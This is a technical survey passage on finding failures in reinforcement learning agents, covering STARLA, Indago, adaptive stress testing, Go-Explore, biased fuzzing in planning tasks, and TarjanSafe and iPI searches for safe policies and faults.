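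Novelty should help most when the agent earns the same reward in every run until it fails. In that case, a fuzzer guided by falling rewards can't distinguish a near miss from a safe run, but novelty at least stops it from repeating the same tests. Novelty should be similarly useful late in a long campaign, when small changes to the known seeds no longer lower the reward.

Guiding a fuzzer by novelty also needs a measure that takes little computation and describes the agent's behavior in only a few dimensions, as in Lunar Lander. Finding one requires some knowledge of the task, so a tester without that knowledge has good reason to keep reward in the score as well.

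## Guiding a search towards violations

Reward is a convenient part of a fuzzer's score, but it can steer the search away from dangerous runs. Suppose a driving agent earns reward for speed and loses it only in a collision. Its fastest runs then earn the most, even when they nearly end in a crash, so a fuzzer that looks for low reward will discard them. Several tools therefore estimate the risk of a violation more directly and focus their tests where the estimate is high.

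### Learning from recorded runs which ones fail

Zolfagharian and colleagues search for failing runs of the agent with STARLA, which needs a finite set of actions, a deterministic policy and recordings of runs from training. They describe it as working without access to the agent's internals, but it groups states using the agent's Q-values, its estimates of the return from each action. A tester who can only watch the agent act would need another way to group states.

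STARLA puts two states in the same *abstract state* if, for every action a,

⌈Q(s₁, a)/d⌉ = ⌈Q(s₂, a)/d⌉,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up and d sets how coarse the grouping is. With two actions and d = 1, a state with Q-values of 12.3 and 9.8 belongs with one whose values are 12.9 and 9.1, because both round up to 13 and 10. Details that don't affect the agent's estimates, such as a parked car at the far end of the street, no longer create new states.

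The next step trains a *random forest*, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to recognise runs with a violation. Its input is a list of which abstract states a run visited. For Cart Pole, the training data came from 2,111 runs, of which 733 contained a violation. Accuracy on held-out runs depended heavily on d:

| d | Abstract states | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 195,073 | 63% |
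| 0.1 | 15,206 | 92% |
| 1 | 1,035 | 97% |
| 10 | 48 | 79% |
| 100 | 4 | 77% |

The finest grouping was useless, since always answering "no violation" would be right about 65% of the time. It has so many abstract states that two runs share almost none, so the forest has nothing to generalise from. With only four abstract states, safe and unsafe runs look much the same.

A genetic algorithm then looks for runs that score low on any of three measures:

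- the total reward
- 1 minus the forest's estimated probability of a violation
- the agent's certainty, which is the average gap between the probability of the action it chose and that of the runner-up

Low certainty is useful because a small change may make the agent act differently. STARLA uses an algorithm called MOSA, which keeps the best runs for each of the three measures rather than adding the measures together. MOSA also archives every run that passes the threshold for at least one measure.

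STARLA creates most new candidates by crossover, which joins the start of one run to the end of another at a point where both pass through the same abstract state. This takes no simulation, but the joined run may be impossible. Mutation slightly changes one state in a run, such as the cart's position, and lets the agent continue from there. When the search ends, STARLA executes the archived runs and keeps those that actually end in a violation.

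The final check is somewhat lenient. If the agent picks a different action from the recorded one, STARLA replaces the real state with the recorded state and continues if the agent then picks the recorded action. Zolfagharian and colleagues justify this by comparing it to sensor noise, and report that 94% of these substitutions in Cart Pole had a cosine distance below 0.25. But a cosine distance of 0.25 corresponds to an angle of about 41 degrees between two vectors, and cosine distance ignores their magnitude, so two very different states can have a distance of zero. Some of the confirmed violations may therefore depend on observations the agent would not have received.

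The experiments counted a violation in Cart Pole when the cart left the track, but not when the pole fell. In a modified Mountain Car, a violation meant crossing the left edge. STARLA ran 20 times per task, and random testing had the same number of runs:

| Task | Runs | Violations, STARLA | Violations, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 5,441 | 2,367 | 1,789 |
| Cart Pole, counting STARLA's initial runs | 6,941 | 2,861 | 2,291 |
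| Mountain Car | 2,948 | 466 | 390 |
| Mountain Car, counting STARLA's initial runs | 4,448 | 657 | 591 |

STARLA begins with 1,500 random runs, and its advantage over random testing shrinks when these runs count towards the budget, from 32% to 25% in Cart Pole and from 19% to 11% in Mountain Car. Random testing already found a violation in one Cart Pole run out of three, so the experiment provides little evidence about agents that rarely fail. Both methods also had the same number of runs, not the same amount of time. STARLA took 65 minutes on average in Mountain Car, or about 1.3 seconds per run in the smaller budget. Kang and colleagues' random tests took 0.07 seconds each there, although on different hardware. Zolfagharian and colleagues accept that random testing might perform better when the simulator is fast.

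The violations were also used for diagnosis, by training decision trees on them to produce short rules. One rule describes a cart close to the right-hand edge with the pole leaning far to the right, where the agent can keep the pole up only by driving off the track. Letting the pole fall would have avoided the violation, so the task and the safety requirement conflict in this situation. A count of failures would not reveal that conflict.

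### Predicting failure before the run

STARLA's forest can only evaluate a sequence of states. *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2023) presents Indago, which predicts failure from the starting configuration alone and so can reject a test without running it.

An agent usually trains on thousands of varied starting configurations and fails in some of them. Indago trains a small neural network to distinguish the configurations where the agent failed from those where it succeeded. It first discards data from the earliest part of training, when the agent acted almost at random and would have failed anywhere. The network then serves as a *surrogate model*, a fast substitute for running the agent.

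To create one test, Indago starts from a random configuration or one in which the agent failed during training. It searches for changes that raise the predicted chance of failure, and runs the agent only on the best configuration it finds. It searches using either hill climbing, which repeatedly moves to the best of several small variations, or a genetic algorithm. The changes can be random, or Indago can calculate which parameter most influences the prediction and change that one. In a parking task, such a change might turn the car to face away from its parking space.

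The three tasks were parking a car, keeping a simulated humanoid on its feet and driving along a track whose shape was part of the configuration. Training continued until the agent had succeeded in 100 episodes in a row, so failures were rare. Each method produced 100 configurations, and the averages over ten repetitions were:

| Method | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
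| Sampling | 13 | 1 | 5 |
| Indago, hill climbing | 13 | 3 | 11 |
| Indago, genetic algorithm | 27 | 4 | 42 |

In the Indago rows, the search starts from training failures and uses influence-guided changes. *Sampling* is an earlier method that generates many random configurations and runs the agent on the one with the highest predicted chance of failure. It uses the same classifier as Indago, so the gap between them shows what the search adds. In Parking, hill climbing did not increase the number of failures. Biagiola and Tonella suggest that random configurations are easy to generate there and mostly involve discrete choices, so a large random sample will probably include some that make the agent fail. Driving tracks have to satisfy complicated rules, so modifying a valid track is more efficient than generating a new one.

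These comparisons are again per test, so they exclude the time spent searching. Indago spent 5 seconds searching for each Parking configuration. If a run takes t seconds, a hit rate 13 times as high as random testing's saves time only when 13t > t + 5, or when t is more than about 0.4 seconds. Runs in a full-scale driving simulator easily take longer than that.

To check whether the failures were avoidable, Biagiola and Tonella also continued training the agents on the failing configurations. The agents learned to handle all of them, which is good evidence that the tests exposed weaknesses in the agents rather than starting them in states where failure was unavoidable.

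### Looking for the most likely failure

STARLA and Indago don't account for how likely a failure is in use. A crash that requires a pedestrian to sprint at the car is less worrying than one that requires only a slight hesitation. *Adaptive stress testing* searches for the most likely sequence of events that ends in failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) applied the method to a prototype of the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS X and found several categories of near mid-air collision, which were reported to the developers. The paper also used a version of the method to compare ACAS X with a baseline, the existing system TCAS.

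Here the tester controls the environment while the system under test reacts. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes the loop. A *solver* chooses a disturbance, such as a gust of wind or a pedestrian's change of pace. The simulator applies it, lets the system under test respond, and returns the likelihood of the disturbance and whether a failure has occurred. The solver can be a tree search or a reinforcement learning agent in its own right. Its aim is to

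maximise P(s₀, a₀, …, sₜ, aₜ) subject to sₜ ∈ E,

where each a is a disturbance and E is the set of failure states. The tester decides what belongs in E. For a car, *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (2021) suggests collisions or near misses.

The probability of a sequence is the product of its disturbances' probabilities. The solver takes logarithms to turn this product into a sum, so it can receive one term as a reward at each step. Suppose one crash needs three disturbances with a probability of 0.1 each, and another needs one with a probability of 0.01 and two with 0.9 each. The first crash has a probability of 0.001 and a total log-likelihood of −6.9. The second has a probability of 0.0081 and a total log-likelihood of −4.8, so the solver should rank the second crash higher, even though it includes the least likely disturbance.

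A run that ends without a failure receives a large penalty. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, print the step reward as −log P, which would favour unlikely disturbances. Their text makes clear that unlikely disturbances should be penalised more, so the reward should be log P.

This objective scores the right answer highest but does little to guide the solver towards it. Until the solver finds a failure, every run gets the same final penalty, and scores differ only in the likelihood of the disturbances. The solver can therefore improve its score by choosing likely disturbances, which a good system will survive. The usual remedy is to make the penalty depend on how close the run came to failing. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) gives the standard form as −d, where d is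 the miss distance. But the tester needs to know the task well enough to define such a distance.

One of the solvers is *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds a tree of disturbances and at each point picks the one with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c √(log N(s) / N(s, a)).

Q is the average return so far, N(s) is the number of visits to the state, and N(s, a) is the number of times the solver has tried the disturbance there. The second term is a bonus that favours disturbances the solver has seldom tried. After 100 visits to a state, a disturbance tried 80 times gets a bonus of 0.24c, and one tried 5 times gets 0.96c. If the simulator hides its state, the 2018 version searches over the simulator's random seeds, which lets it repeat a run exactly.

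### Borrowing exploration from Go-Explore

Koren and Kochenderfer asked whether a solver could work without a miss distance. They used *Go-Explore*, an algorithm that had set records on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player must complete several sub-tasks before earning any reward.

Go-Explore saves its progress, as the search in the corridor does. It keeps a pool of *cells*, each with the sequence of disturbances that led to it. It picks a cell, replays the sequence to return to it, and continues with random disturbances. It adds any new cell to the pool, and replaces a known cell's sequence when it finds a better or shorter one.

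The solver chooses a cell by combining an estimate of the cell's value with a bonus for cells it has explored little. With the published settings, the bonus multiplies a cell's score by about 4.5 if the solver has visited the cell once and never started from it. The factor drops to 1.4 after the solver has started from the cell once, and to 1.04 after 100 visits and 100 starts.

Koren and Kochenderfer treat the simulator as a black box, so their solver needs no access to the simulator's state. They define a cell by the step number and the latest disturbance, rounded to a coarse value. Two runs therefore share a cell if they had a similar disturbance at step 30, even if the pedestrian is in a different place. This means the solver can discard a promising run.

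In their experiment, a car approached a crossing at 25 miles per hour as a pedestrian stepped out. The solver controlled six numbers at each step, two each for the pedestrian's acceleration and for the errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and velocity. The car followed a formula for driving in traffic, not a trained policy, but the method would work in the same way with an agent. Each solver had 100 iterations:

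| Scenario | Steps | Miss distance in the reward | Reinforcement learning | Tree search | Go-Explore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50 | yes | most likely failure | failure | failure |
| Medium | 50 | no | none | most likely failure | failure |
| Hard | 100 | no | none | none | failure |

Reinforcement learning made the best use of the miss distance but found nothing without it. However, the medium scenario also started the pedestrian six metres from the centre of the car's lane instead of four, so the lack of a miss distance may not be the only reason it failed. Tree search succeeded in the medium scenario but failed in the hard one, which differs only in dividing the same five seconds into 100 steps instead of 50. The paper reports no repetitions and no purely random baseline, so a solver's failure in one scenario may partly be bad luck.

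Go-Explore's failures were not the most likely ones, as expected from a method that explores with uniformly random disturbances. Koren and Kochenderfer improved them with the *backward algorithm*, which trains a reinforcement learning solver from the last step of a known failure, then from the step before it, and so on back to the start. The solver only has to learn a little more of the path each round. The algorithm produced more likely failures in every case, including when it started from failures found by the other two solvers. It also used batches ten times as large as the original search, so some of the gain may come from the extra simulation.

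### Random walks with a bias

The guidance can also be much looser. In *New Fuzzing Biases for Action Policy Testing*, Eisenhut, Schuler and colleagues (2024) test agents on planning problems where actions have no random effects and the tester has an exact model of the task. They generate test states by random walks in which some steps are more likely than others. A *bug* here is a state from which the agent does worse than the best possible plan, either by taking a less efficient route to the goal or by failing to reach it. Most such bugs need not involve a violation.

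The fuzzer keeps a pool of states, picks one at random and walks up to five steps from it. At each step, it scores the possible next states and chooses one with probability proportional to its score. With scores of 8, 6 and 2, the probabilities are 50%, 37.5% and 12.5%. The fuzzer then adds the last state of the walk to the pool.

An older bias scores a state by the cost of the agent's run from there. But a run may be expensive because the goal is far away, not because the agent is wandering. The three new biases instead look at the shape of the run. For each pair of states on it, sᵢ and a later sⱼ, they take the cost of the agent's path between the two and subtract an estimate:

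- *Loopiness* subtracts the distance from sⱼ back to sᵢ. It is high when the agent has travelled a long way and is nearly back where it was.
- *Detour* subtracts the distance from sᵢ to sⱼ. It is high when there was a much shorter way.
- *Surface* subtracts the progress towards the goal, which is the goal distance at sᵢ minus the goal distance at sⱼ.

Each bias uses the largest value over all pairs. Suppose a delivery robot takes 10 steps from A to B. The direct route takes 4 steps, a one-way passage leads back from B to A in 2, and the distance to the goal is 12 from A and 9 from B. The pair has a loopiness of 10 − 2 = 8, a detour of 10 − 4 = 6 and a surface value of 10 − (12 − 9) = 7. The surface value is higher than the detour because B is not on the best route from A to the goal.

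With exact distances, a positive detour or surface value proves that a solvable state is a bug. Exact distances usually take too long to compute, so the fuzzer uses a standard estimate that ignores the ways in which one action can undo the results of another. Eisenhut and colleagues then ran an automatic oracle on every state in the pool. For one type of neural policy, it confirmed these shares as bugs:

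| Task | Uniform walk | Run cost | Detour | Surface | Loopiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | 47.6% | 78.7% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 81.4% |
| Beluga | 35.9% | 41.7% | 51.8% | 44.4% | 41.1% |
| Woodworking | 55.6% | 78.2% | 81.1% | 88.5% | 75.9% |
| Floortile | 11.3% | 5.2% | 5.2% | 4.0% | 4.1% |

In Storage, the older bias accounted for most of the improvement, and the new ones added less than three percentage points. In Beluga, a simplified version of a problem in unloading aircraft parts, the detour bias improved on run cost by ten percentage points. In 12 of the 18 combinations of task and policy type, at least one new bias beat both the uniform walk and run cost, but no bias was best in all 18. Eisenhut and colleagues doubt that further biases would help much, because even exact distances generally made little difference.

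### When the guide misleads

Floortile is an exception, since every bias roughly halved the share of bugs there or reduced it further. The likely cause is that all the biased walks give top priority to states from which the agent clearly fails. The agent may fail from such a state because no agent could reach the goal, in which case the state is not a bug. The fuzzer filters out some of these states with a quick check, but the check can miss others.

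A smaller comparison with exact distances supports this explanation. In Floortile, the confirmed share rose to 31.4% with the exact surface bias, which discards a state if it finds the goal unreachable. The share was 8.5% with the uniform walk on the same number of states, and 3.9% with the surface bias using estimated distances. It was also 3.9% with the exact detour bias, which doesn't discard unsolvable states.

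A learned predictor can also mislead a search, because searching for the highest predicted risk finds places where the prediction is much too high as well as places where it is right. STARLA's forest was 99% accurate on recorded Mountain Car runs, yet only 16% of the runs that STARLA executed contained a violation, compared with 13% for random testing. Some of the executed runs entered the archive because of low reward or low certainty, so not every run without a violation was the forest's mistake. But the forest was trained on complete, real runs, including their final states, and may have partly learned to detect violations that had already happened. During the search, it was applied to runs stitched together from two others.

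Indago's success did not track its classifier's accuracy on recorded data either. When the classifier predicted failure on held-out training configurations, it was right 24% of the time in Parking, 62% in Humanoid and 25% in Driving. Humanoid had the best classifier but the fewest failures, while the genetic algorithm found 42 failures per 100 tests in Driving using a weak classifier. A classifier whose failure predictions are usually wrong can still be useful if it steers the search roughly towards failures that would otherwise be rare.

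### Local optima and repeated failures

Hill climbing stops when no small change improves the score. If a parking agent fails only when the car faces the wrong way and the neighbouring space is occupied, and neither change alone raises the predicted risk, the search won't make the first one. Miss distance can cause a similar problem. In the crossing experiment, the penalty depended on the distance between the car and the pedestrian at the end of the run. A run in which the car brakes properly and waits a metre from the pedestrian scores almost as well as a collision, and small changes to that run may only make the car stop a little earlier or later.

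A search that succeeds can also get stuck finding the same failure repeatedly. Biagiola and Tonella grouped the failures into clusters and measured how evenly each method's failures were spread, from 0% if they were all in one cluster to 100% if every cluster had the same number. In Parking, the genetic algorithm's 27 failures scored 2% for the variety of their starting configurations, while hill climbing's 13 scored 93%. In Driving, the genetic algorithm's tracks scored 98% for variety, but the agent's trajectories on them scored only 13%, so the 42 failures might result from one or two mistakes.

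The stronger optimiser probably produced less varied tests because its searches more often converged on similar configurations. Indago runs a separate search for each test, so if every search reaches the configuration with the highest predicted risk, all 100 tests will be nearly the same. Hill climbing tends to stop at the nearest peak in predicted risk, so searches from different starting points end in different places.

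### Failures that training did not show

Indago's predictor learns from past failures, so it is likely to find more of the same kind. Sometimes replaying those failures is enough, without a search. When Biagiola and Tonella replayed the training failures in Parking, the fully trained agent failed in 31 of them, more than either version of Indago found. Replaying found 13 failures in Driving, about as many as hill climbing, but only 1 in Humanoid. Replaying takes almost no effort and should be part of any comparison with a predictor trained on the same data.

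In a second experiment, the agents trained in easier environments and learned to handle nearly everything that had once made them fail. Replaying then found only one or two failures per task. Hill climbing found about three when guided by a classifier, but it found 12 in Humanoid and 10 in Driving when guided by a model that predicted *how close* a run would come to failing. Such a model can learn from near misses, which are more common than failures. In Parking, hill climbing with this model found only three, perhaps because the measure of difficulty was the length of the run, and a long run may just mean that the car started far from its space.

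STARLA has a related limitation. Its forest has no input for abstract states that were missing from its training data, so it ignores them. The training data contained 1,035 abstract states, and when Zolfagharian and colleagues ran the Cart Pole agent again, it entered an average of 209 new ones. STARLA's abstraction could also hide the most serious mistakes. If the agent wrongly values a dangerous state as highly as a safe one, the two may fall into the same abstract state, and the forest can't distinguish them.

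### What restarts and novelty can repair

Restarting from a new random point helps a search avoid getting stuck in local optima. It also adds variety, as long as each search stays close to its starting point. Indago's genetic algorithm replaces its worst configurations with new ones as it runs, but this didn't prevent the repeated failures in Parking. The algorithm still returned only the configuration with the highest predicted risk, and new configurations with low scores had little effect on which one that was.

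The choice of restart points matters too. In Driving, hill climbing with influence-guided changes found 11 failures when it started from old training failures and only 2 when it started from random tracks. In Humanoid, random starts did at least as well, finding 4 failures compared with 3 from old training failures.

A novelty term, which adds λ times a novelty score to the predicted risk, deals with repetition more directly. For example, one configuration may have a risk of 0.9 but a novelty of only 0.1 because it closely resembles a known failure, while another has a risk of 0.3 and a novelty of 0.9. The search ranks the second higher once λ is above 0.75. The term also directs some tests to configurations with low predicted risk, where the predictor may have missed a kind of failure. MAP-Elites gets a similar effect from its grid of behaviours and has no λ to choose.

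Restarts don't correct a predictor that is wrong everywhere, because every new climb follows the same false scores. Favouring novelty can reduce the predictor's influence on the search but doesn't make it more accurate. The simplest correction is to retrain the predictor on the test results, as Zolfagharian and colleagues suggest for newly discovered abstract states. Neither novelty nor retraining would have helped much in Floortile, where the fuzzer needed to determine whether the agent could have succeeded at all.

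## Fuzzing first, then searching for a way the failure could have been avoided

Suppose a tree falls onto the road just in front of a fast-moving car. The car hits it, and a test that checks only for collisions counts this as the driver's failure, although nobody could have stopped in time. Tappler and colleagues largely avoid this problem by first searching for a run that succeeds, then starting the agent from points along it. A tester can also work in the opposite order, using a fuzzer to find a run that ends badly and then searching for a way the agent could have avoided it.

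*Debugging a Policy* (Steinmetz, Fišer and colleagues, 2022) defined this idea in general terms. A state is a *bug* if some other policy would do better from it than the agent does. "Better" can mean reaching the goal at a lower cost, reaching it at all, or avoiding a violation. The experiments covered the first two, in deterministic planning tasks.

In the experiments, the share of failures that could have been avoided varied widely between tasks. The agents were ASNets, neural networks that learn from small planning tasks and then act in larger ones, and random walks supplied the test states. In Floortile, a task with dead ends, the goal could be reached from only 4.6% of the states where the agents failed. The share was 1.1% in a variant of Blocksworld, a block-stacking task, and zero in a task called Spanner. The agents were not to blame for the other failures in these three tasks, because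 the random walk had probably reached a dead end before the agent took over. In six other tasks every action can be undone, so all the failures were avoidable.

### Proving a bug without finding the best plan

Deciding whether a state is a bug is as hard as planning, and people often train agents because planning is too slow. Steinmetz and colleagues therefore use oracles that confirm only some bugs.

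Quick estimates of the best possible cost don't help. Suppose the agent reaches the goal at a cost of 10, and an estimate proves that every plan costs at least 6. The best plan might still cost 10, so the tester has to find a plan that costs less than 10 to show that the agent could have done better. Steinmetz and colleagues prove that comparing the state with a second one doesn't remove this need if the tester has only upper bounds, like the agent's cost, and lower bounds, like the estimate.

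There are several cheap ways to look for a better plan:

- *Lookahead* tries every sequence of up to two actions and then lets the agent continue. If the agent now reaches the goal, it could have done so from the original state.
- A tool called Aras takes the agent's own plan and tries to improve it.
- If every action has an inverse, the agent could go back to an earlier state. Suppose it needs a cost of 10 from there and going back costs 2. A plan of cost 12 then exists, so a run that costs 15 reveals a bug.

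In the six tasks with undoable actions, lookahead confirmed between 20% and 98% of the avoidable failures. Two better actions therefore often rescued the agent, but not reliably.

To compare fuzzing biases such as loopiness and detour, Eisenhut and colleagues used an oracle that derives a bound on one state's plan cost from a bound on another's. If one state is known to have a plan of cost 5 or less, and a second state's minimum plan cost is known to be at least 2 lower than the first's, then the second has a plan of cost 3 or less. The second state is a bug if the agent's cost from there is more than 3.

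All of these need a model of the task, or at least knowledge of its structure. *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations* (Eniser, Gros and colleagues, 2022) needs only a simulator and a way to make a situation easier. On a simulated highway, for example, this means removing one of the other cars. Any way of driving through the heavier traffic should also work in the lighter traffic, so if the agent gets through the first but crashes in the second, the crash was avoidable. The change has to be small, because an agent that copes with a hard situation will rarely fail in a much easier one.

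In environments with chance, a state is a bug if the agent fails from it more often than the best policy would. Estimating failure rates takes many runs, so there is also a faster check that uses a fixed random seed. That check can count a good decision as a mistake because of bad luck. For example, a crash may happen under that seed in the lane that is safer on average. The oracles found thousands of distinct bugs in three simple games.

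*Gimitest* (2026), a paper on a testing tool of the same name, applies this oracle to Cart Pole by reducing the pole's starting angle, and reports over 100 bugs. A smaller angle isn't always easier, because a pole that leans left while swinging right may need the extra room that a larger angle gives. But Cart Pole has no chance events, so the verdict is still correct if some policy can balance the pole from the smaller angle, which is likely for most starts.

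### A bug and a fault in a driving example

A confirmed bug shows only that the agent goes wrong somewhere after a given state, not which decision was wrong. For violations, *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning* (Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues, 2025) adds the step of identifying that decision.

They call a state *safe* if some policy avoids every violation from it, however chance events turn out. They call the remaining states unsafe, which is also their word for states where a violation has already happened. *Exposed* is a clearer name for a state that is not safe, because bad luck can cause a violation there however well the agent plays. With these terms:

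- A *bug* is a safe state from which the agent may still enter an unsafe one.
- A *fault* is a decision, namely an action the agent takes in a safe state that may lead to an exposed one.

Suppose a car is heading for a wall. In each step it can raise its speed by 1, keep it, or lower it by 1, and it then moves that many metres. If it brakes in every step from speed v, it covers (v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1 = v(v − 1)/2 metres before it stops. A state is therefore safe if the wall is further away than that. The agent drives as follows:

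| State | Distance to wall | Speed | Braking distance | Safe? | Agent's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₀ | 20 | 3 | 3 | yes | accelerate |
| s₁ | 16 | 4 | 6 | yes | accelerate |
| s₂ | 11 | 5 | 10 | yes | keep speed |
| s₃ | 6 | 5 | 10 | no | brake |
| s₄ | 2 | 4 | 6 | no | brake |

The last action moves the car 3 metres when only 2 are left, so it hits the wall. The first three states are bugs, because the car could still have stopped from each of them. The only fault is at s₂, where the car keeps its speed constant. Accelerating at s₀ and s₁ uses up most of the margin but leaves the car able to stop, and braking at s₃ and s₄ is right but too late.

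Any run that starts in a safe state and ends in a violation contains at least one fault, because it must at some step move from a safe state to an exposed one. In a deterministic environment it contains exactly one, since the run cannot return from an exposed state to a safe one. The exposed states are then the ones Tappler and colleagues call bad, and a fault is a fatal choice at a boundary state. In a stochastic environment, a lucky outcome can return the run to a safe state, where the agent may commit a second fault.

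Steinmetz and colleagues had left finding individual wrong decisions as an open problem, partly because an agent can fail to reach a goal without making a wrong decision. For example, an agent that walks back and forth between two rooms, both next to the exit, never leaves, although it could still reach the exit after every step. Testing for safety violations doesn't have this problem, because walking back and forth forever breaks no safety rule.

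### Finding the unsafe run

The fuzzer of Jain and colleagues picks a random initial state and lets the agent choose every action. It controls only how chance events turn out, so every run it produces could also happen without the fuzzer. It steers towards violations, which makes it closer to a directed search than to an ordinary fuzzer. Adaptive stress testing also steers towards violations but, unlike this fuzzer, considers how likely each event is.

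To extend a run, the fuzzer does the following:

1. List the states that could follow from the agent's next action. If one is a violation, go there and stop.
2. Estimate how far each state is from a violation. If there is a tie for the closest, look one step further ahead, and repeat until one state is closest or the search reaches its depth limit.
3. Move to the closest state in the last layer, or pick one at random from all the states seen, with weights of e^(−h), where h is the estimated distance.

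With random picking, states at distances 1, 2 and 3 have probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%.

The fuzzer computes the distance from the formula that defines a violation. If a truck must not pass position 100, its distance at position 93 is 7. When a violation requires several conditions, the fuzzer adds their distances, and when any one of them is enough, it uses the smallest. This estimate can ignore speed, so a parked truck at 93 seems closer to a violation than a fast one at 80. Looking ahead partly corrects this, because the fast truck soon gets closer.

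Jain and colleagues compared five configurations on 13 benchmarks, with 1,000 runs of each configuration per benchmark instance. Two had no limit on the lookahead, and two looked one step ahead. The fifth was a baseline that chose among the possible outcomes uniformly at random. The agents were neural networks trained with Q-learning, and Jain and colleagues deliberately picked ones that were not safe. The results fall into three groups:

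| Benchmarks | Biased compared with uniform sampling |
|---|---|
| Bouncing ball, car following, Cart Pole, inverted pendulum | identical, because these tasks have no chance events to steer |
| Two versions of Blocksworld | no violations with any configuration |
| Two sliding-tile puzzles, an aircraft-unloading task (Beluga), four versions of a truck on a line | more violations with bias, most of all with unlimited lookahead |

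The paper gives the counts only in a bar chart, without exact figures. Unlimited lookahead took by far the most time, and the comparison gives each configuration the same number of runs rather than the same amount of time. Still, the chart of run times ends at about 2,500 seconds per 1,000 runs, so even the slowest configuration seems to have averaged at most about 2.5 seconds per run.

The deterministic group shows this fuzzer's main weakness. In these cases it can vary only the initial state, which it picks at random. To guide that choice, a tester would need one of the fuzzers that mutate starting conditions.

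### Searching for a safe policy

Once the fuzzer has found an unsafe run, a search determines which of its states were safe. The most effective method in the experiments was *TarjanSafe*, a depth-first search based on Tarjan's algorithm for finding loops in a graph. It tries the actions available in a state one by one. An action is safe only if all its possible outcomes are, so the search checks each outcome in the same way. If every action has an unsafe outcome, the state is unsafe, and the search records this to avoid proving it again.

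Tappler and colleagues' search ignores an action that leads back to a state it has already visited. TarjanSafe counts such a return as a success, because an agent that can loop forever never commits a violation. The loop may have exits that TarjanSafe hasn't examined yet, so it treats the states in the loop as provisionally safe and confirms them only after examining everything reachable from them under the policy it is building.

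Jain and colleagues find the faults by working backwards from the violation. In the driving example, they start at s₄, which is exposed because the wall is 2 metres away and even braking moves the car 3 metres. At s₃, braking leads to s₄, and the other two actions don't help either, so s₃ is also exposed. At s₂, braking leads to a state with 7 metres left at speed 4. From there the car can stop and stay where it is, which is a loop, so s₂ is safe. Keeping the speed at s₂ is a fault because it takes the car from a safe state to an exposed one. The search continues back to s₀ because, in an environment with randomness, there could be another fault earlier in the run.

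### Staying close to the agent's own policy

Jain and colleagues also consider a narrower question, which is whether the agent could have stayed safe by changing at most r decisions in any one run. They compute the answer from a cost J. Overruling the agent costs 1, following it costs 0, and a violation costs r + 1. For any state that is neither a violation nor a goal,

J(s) = min over actions a of [c(s, a) + max over outcomes s′ of J(s′)],

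where c(s, a) is 1 if a differs from the agent's choice and 0 otherwise. Goal states cost nothing. The state is safe within r changes if J(s) ≤ r. The calculation has to start with J = 0 everywhere, because loops give the equation several solutions and only the smallest is correct.

Suppose the driving agent, once forced to brake at s₂, would keep braking until it stopped and then stay there. Then J(s₂) is 1, and changing one decision is enough. But suppose the agent would accelerate again whenever it came to a stop. The alternative policy would then have to keep overruling it forever, so s₂ would still be safe, but no finite number of changes would be enough.

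A developer can use r to judge how serious a bug is, since one that needs a single change may be easier to fix. Jain and colleagues also hoped that a small r would make the search faster.

### Which search worked best

For each benchmark instance, the experiment used up to 1,000 states from the unsafe runs, with a limit of 12 GB of memory and 30 minutes per state. It compared TarjanSafe with three standard algorithms for Markov decision processes. Value iteration, which computes values for the whole state space, nearly always ran out of memory. The other two, LAO* and LRTDP, concentrate on the states that are relevant from a given start state.

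| Question | Best method | How it compared |
|---|---|---|
| Is this state a bug? | TarjanSafe, unlimited changes | usually a fraction of a second; LRTDP slightly slower |
| Is this state exposed? | TarjanSafe, unlimited changes | LRTDP slightly better on the hardest cases |
| Which decisions in a run are faults? | TarjanSafe, unlimited changes | clearly faster than LRTDP and LAO* |
| Does staying safe take more than one change? | TarjanSafe, one change | usually much faster than proving that the state is exposed |

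Limiting the number of changes kept the search from confirming a considerable share of the bugs. Most safe policies that the unlimited search found relied on a loop, and a limited search can't overrule the agent inside a loop. The limit made negative answers faster, but they are weaker evidence because more changes might still avoid the failure.

TarjanSafe found at least one fault in 86% of the unsafe runs, and nearly always exactly one. Every violation from a safe start involves a fault, so the other 14% must have started in exposed states or been too hard for the search to resolve within its limits. The paper doesn't separate these two cases, but the difference matters to a developer, because no policy could have guaranteed safety from an exposed state, whereas the agent may still have committed a fault in a run the search couldn't resolve.

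### When the search gets slow

TarjanSafe's speed depends on the structure of the environment. *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (Schmalz and Jain, 2026) constructs a task that moves at random to one of two states at each of d layers, then returns to the start. TarjanSafe can't confirm any state until it has closed the whole loop, so it follows every path separately. With 40 layers, the task has 82 states but about 1.1 trillion paths.

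The alternative, iPI, starts with a candidate policy and walks through the states that policy can reach. When all the actions in a state lead to exposed states, iPI marks that state as exposed too and tries other actions in earlier states. It repeats the walk until it either completes one without meeting an exposed state or finds that the start state is exposed. Each walk visits a state at most once. Every unsuccessful walk marks at least one new exposed state, so the number of walks can't exceed the number of states.

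On the earlier benchmarks, iPI was about as fast as TarjanSafe. Schmalz and Jain added a version of Flappy Bird in which a bird dodges obstacles and returns to the left edge whenever it reaches the right. This creates one large loop, and iPI was exponentially faster than TarjanSafe at proving its states safe. For exposed states the two methods performed about the same, because a search can establish danger without closing the loop. Starting from the tested agent's own policy didn't make iPI faster, because reordering the actions took extra time.

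The search has to work forwards from the state in question. A method that works backwards from all the violations to the states that lead to them ran out of memory, even though it has a better theoretical guarantee, with a run time that grows only linearly with the number of transitions. The largest instances have 80 variables with up to about 70 values each, or roughly 10¹⁴⁷ combinations, and even the list of violations is too long to store. TarjanSafe and iPI usually return a result within a second because they explore very few of these states.

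### What the verdict leaves out

The search needs a model that lists every possible outcome of an action, but a simulator returns only one outcome per try. A tester with a simulator can repeat each action, as Tappler and colleagues do, but may miss a rare outcome and declare an exposed state safe. If the environment is deterministic and the simulator can restore saved states, one try per action is enough. Without a model, a tester can also use relaxation or run a second agent from the same starting state.

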